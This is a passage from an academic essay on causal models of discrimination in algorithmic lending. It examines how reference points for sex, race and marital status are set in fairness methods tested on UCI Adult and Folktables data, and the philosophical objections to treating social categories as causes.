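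If they are right, the bank's reference point is hard to interpret. Entering "man" on the edge from sex to work history gives the refused woman two more years of work and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. But in a society where being a woman did not shorten careers, couples might divide childcare differently, employers might expect different things of both sexes, and the link between work history and repayment could change. The 76 percent figure would then not describe how she would have done in a fairer society.

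### Perceptions, signals and levels of description

One common defence of causal models is that the cause is a decision-maker's perception of someone's sex or race. A well-known experiment from 2004 sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, which let the researchers change what employers believed about an applicant's race without changing anyone's race. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names.

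Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving a person's race is hard to separate from perceiving other things about them. A prosecutor who takes an arrested person to be Black may also form beliefs about that person's income and criminal record, and studies have found that Black-sounding names trigger both kinds of belief. If a researcher holds these beliefs fixed, the study no longer measures the whole effect of perceiving race. If the researcher lets them vary, someone must decide which of the resulting differences are discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still think empirical tests are possible, but they want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

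Even if the defence succeeds, it covers only part of what Tang and colleagues need. It suits an edge that represents one employer's response to one application. But the edge from sex to work history in the bank's graph combines many employers' decisions, arrangements at home and the woman's own plans, so no single decision-maker's perception could be the cause.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, proposes that experiments of this kind manipulate a signal of race, such as a name. What counts as a signal depends partly on sociological and moral questions, and Weinberger considers the approach compatible with the view that race is socially constructed. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that this answers the original objection. To keep race separate from its signals, the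 analyst would have to treat education, income and social position as signals too. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, a view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

Mossé and colleagues offer a different defence, based on levels of description. Imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. We can explain a peck by saying that the object was crimson or that it was red. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so colour and shade don't belong in one graph as cause and effect, but each can appear in its own graph. The colour graph is a good summary of the shade graph if every shade of red has the same effect on the bird, a condition called causal consistency. Race could similarly summarise ancestry, appearance, name, schooling and social position, and still be the cause of a rejection.

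Whether race is a good summary depends on the facts. Suppose that changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal lowers the rate of interview calls from 10 to 7 percent, while changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it from 10 to 4 percent. Both changes alter the race the résumé suggests, but the second has twice the effect. Researchers would have to decide how to combine these figures into a single effect of race, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly moral. They leave open whether the effects of race are similar enough across settings for it to be a good summary.

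This seems the best defence, because it lets us say that someone's race or sex caused a refusal without denying that society helps to make these categories what they are. However, it requires a category and its constituents to be in separate graphs. The graph Tang and colleagues use for UCI Adult includes sex, marital status, occupation and working hours together. If the last three partly constitute sex, the defence does not support the edges between them and sex. An analyst could draw a more detailed graph without sex in it, and object to edges from childcare duties, career breaks or a woman's name. The algorithm would work as before, since objectionable edges can start from any variable, but banks rarely hold such detailed records.

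Mossé and colleagues also distinguish between asking whether the woman would have got the loan if she had been a man and asking whether she would have got it if being a woman had carried different social norms. Tang and colleagues ask a question similar to the second one: what would have happened if an objectionable mechanism had been ineffective? But a change in norms would probably affect many edges in the causal graph at once, while a reference point changes only one.

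### Treating everyone as married

Marital status is more obviously a social creation than sex, because the law decides who can marry. UCI Adult comes from US census data for 1994, when no state allowed same-sex couples to marry. A different law would have changed who counted as married, and perhaps how marriage was related to income.

In the tests on UCI Adult, the search set marital status to "married" for everyone on the edge from marital status to income. When Tang and colleagues also objected to the edge from marital status to education, the search used "single" there, so the model treated each person as married when predicting income and as single when predicting education. The Folktables results include similar combinations. In New York, for example, the model treated everyone as divorced when predicting income and as married when predicting schooling.

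The data record marital status at the time of the survey, when most adults had long since finished school. A woman's divorce at 45 can't have caused her to leave school at 16, so it is unclear what an edge from current marital status to schooling represents for her. A defender might say that people often study while single and marry later, but the data record their current marital status, not their status while they were studying.

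The edge from marital status to income is more plausible, but it could represent different things. Employers may pay married people more for the same work, or married people may be able to accept better-paid jobs that involve travel at short notice because a partner looks after the children. If employers are biased, treating a single mother as married removes the effect of that bias from her predicted income, but if the difference comes from a partner's help, her predicted income is based on help she does not have. UCI Adult doesn't contain the information needed to tell these cases apart.

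Suppose a single mother has a 60 percent chance of repaying a bank loan, and an otherwise similar married woman has a 75 percent chance because her husband's wage covers the bad months. If the bank treats everyone as married, it estimates a 75 percent chance for both women and lends to both, but the single mother still has only one wage. With the credit score gains and losses from the earlier example, the loan would lower her score by 15 points on average. The bank might help her more by letting her postpone a payment in a bad month, which would partly make up for the missing second wage.

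The reference point may also do little to help women whom marriage itself has held back. Suppose another woman gave up a well-paid job when her children were born and now works part-time. Her file already lists her as married, so entering "married" on the edge to income changes nothing for her. That edge compares people with the same job and hours, so it leaves out the effect of losing the better job. The edge from marital status to job and hours could include that effect, but the search selected "married" there too. The model would assign her the job and hours it predicts for a married person with her other characteristics, and that prediction may already reflect the careers other wives gave up. Affordable childcare could help both her and the single mother, whichever marital status the bank enters for them.
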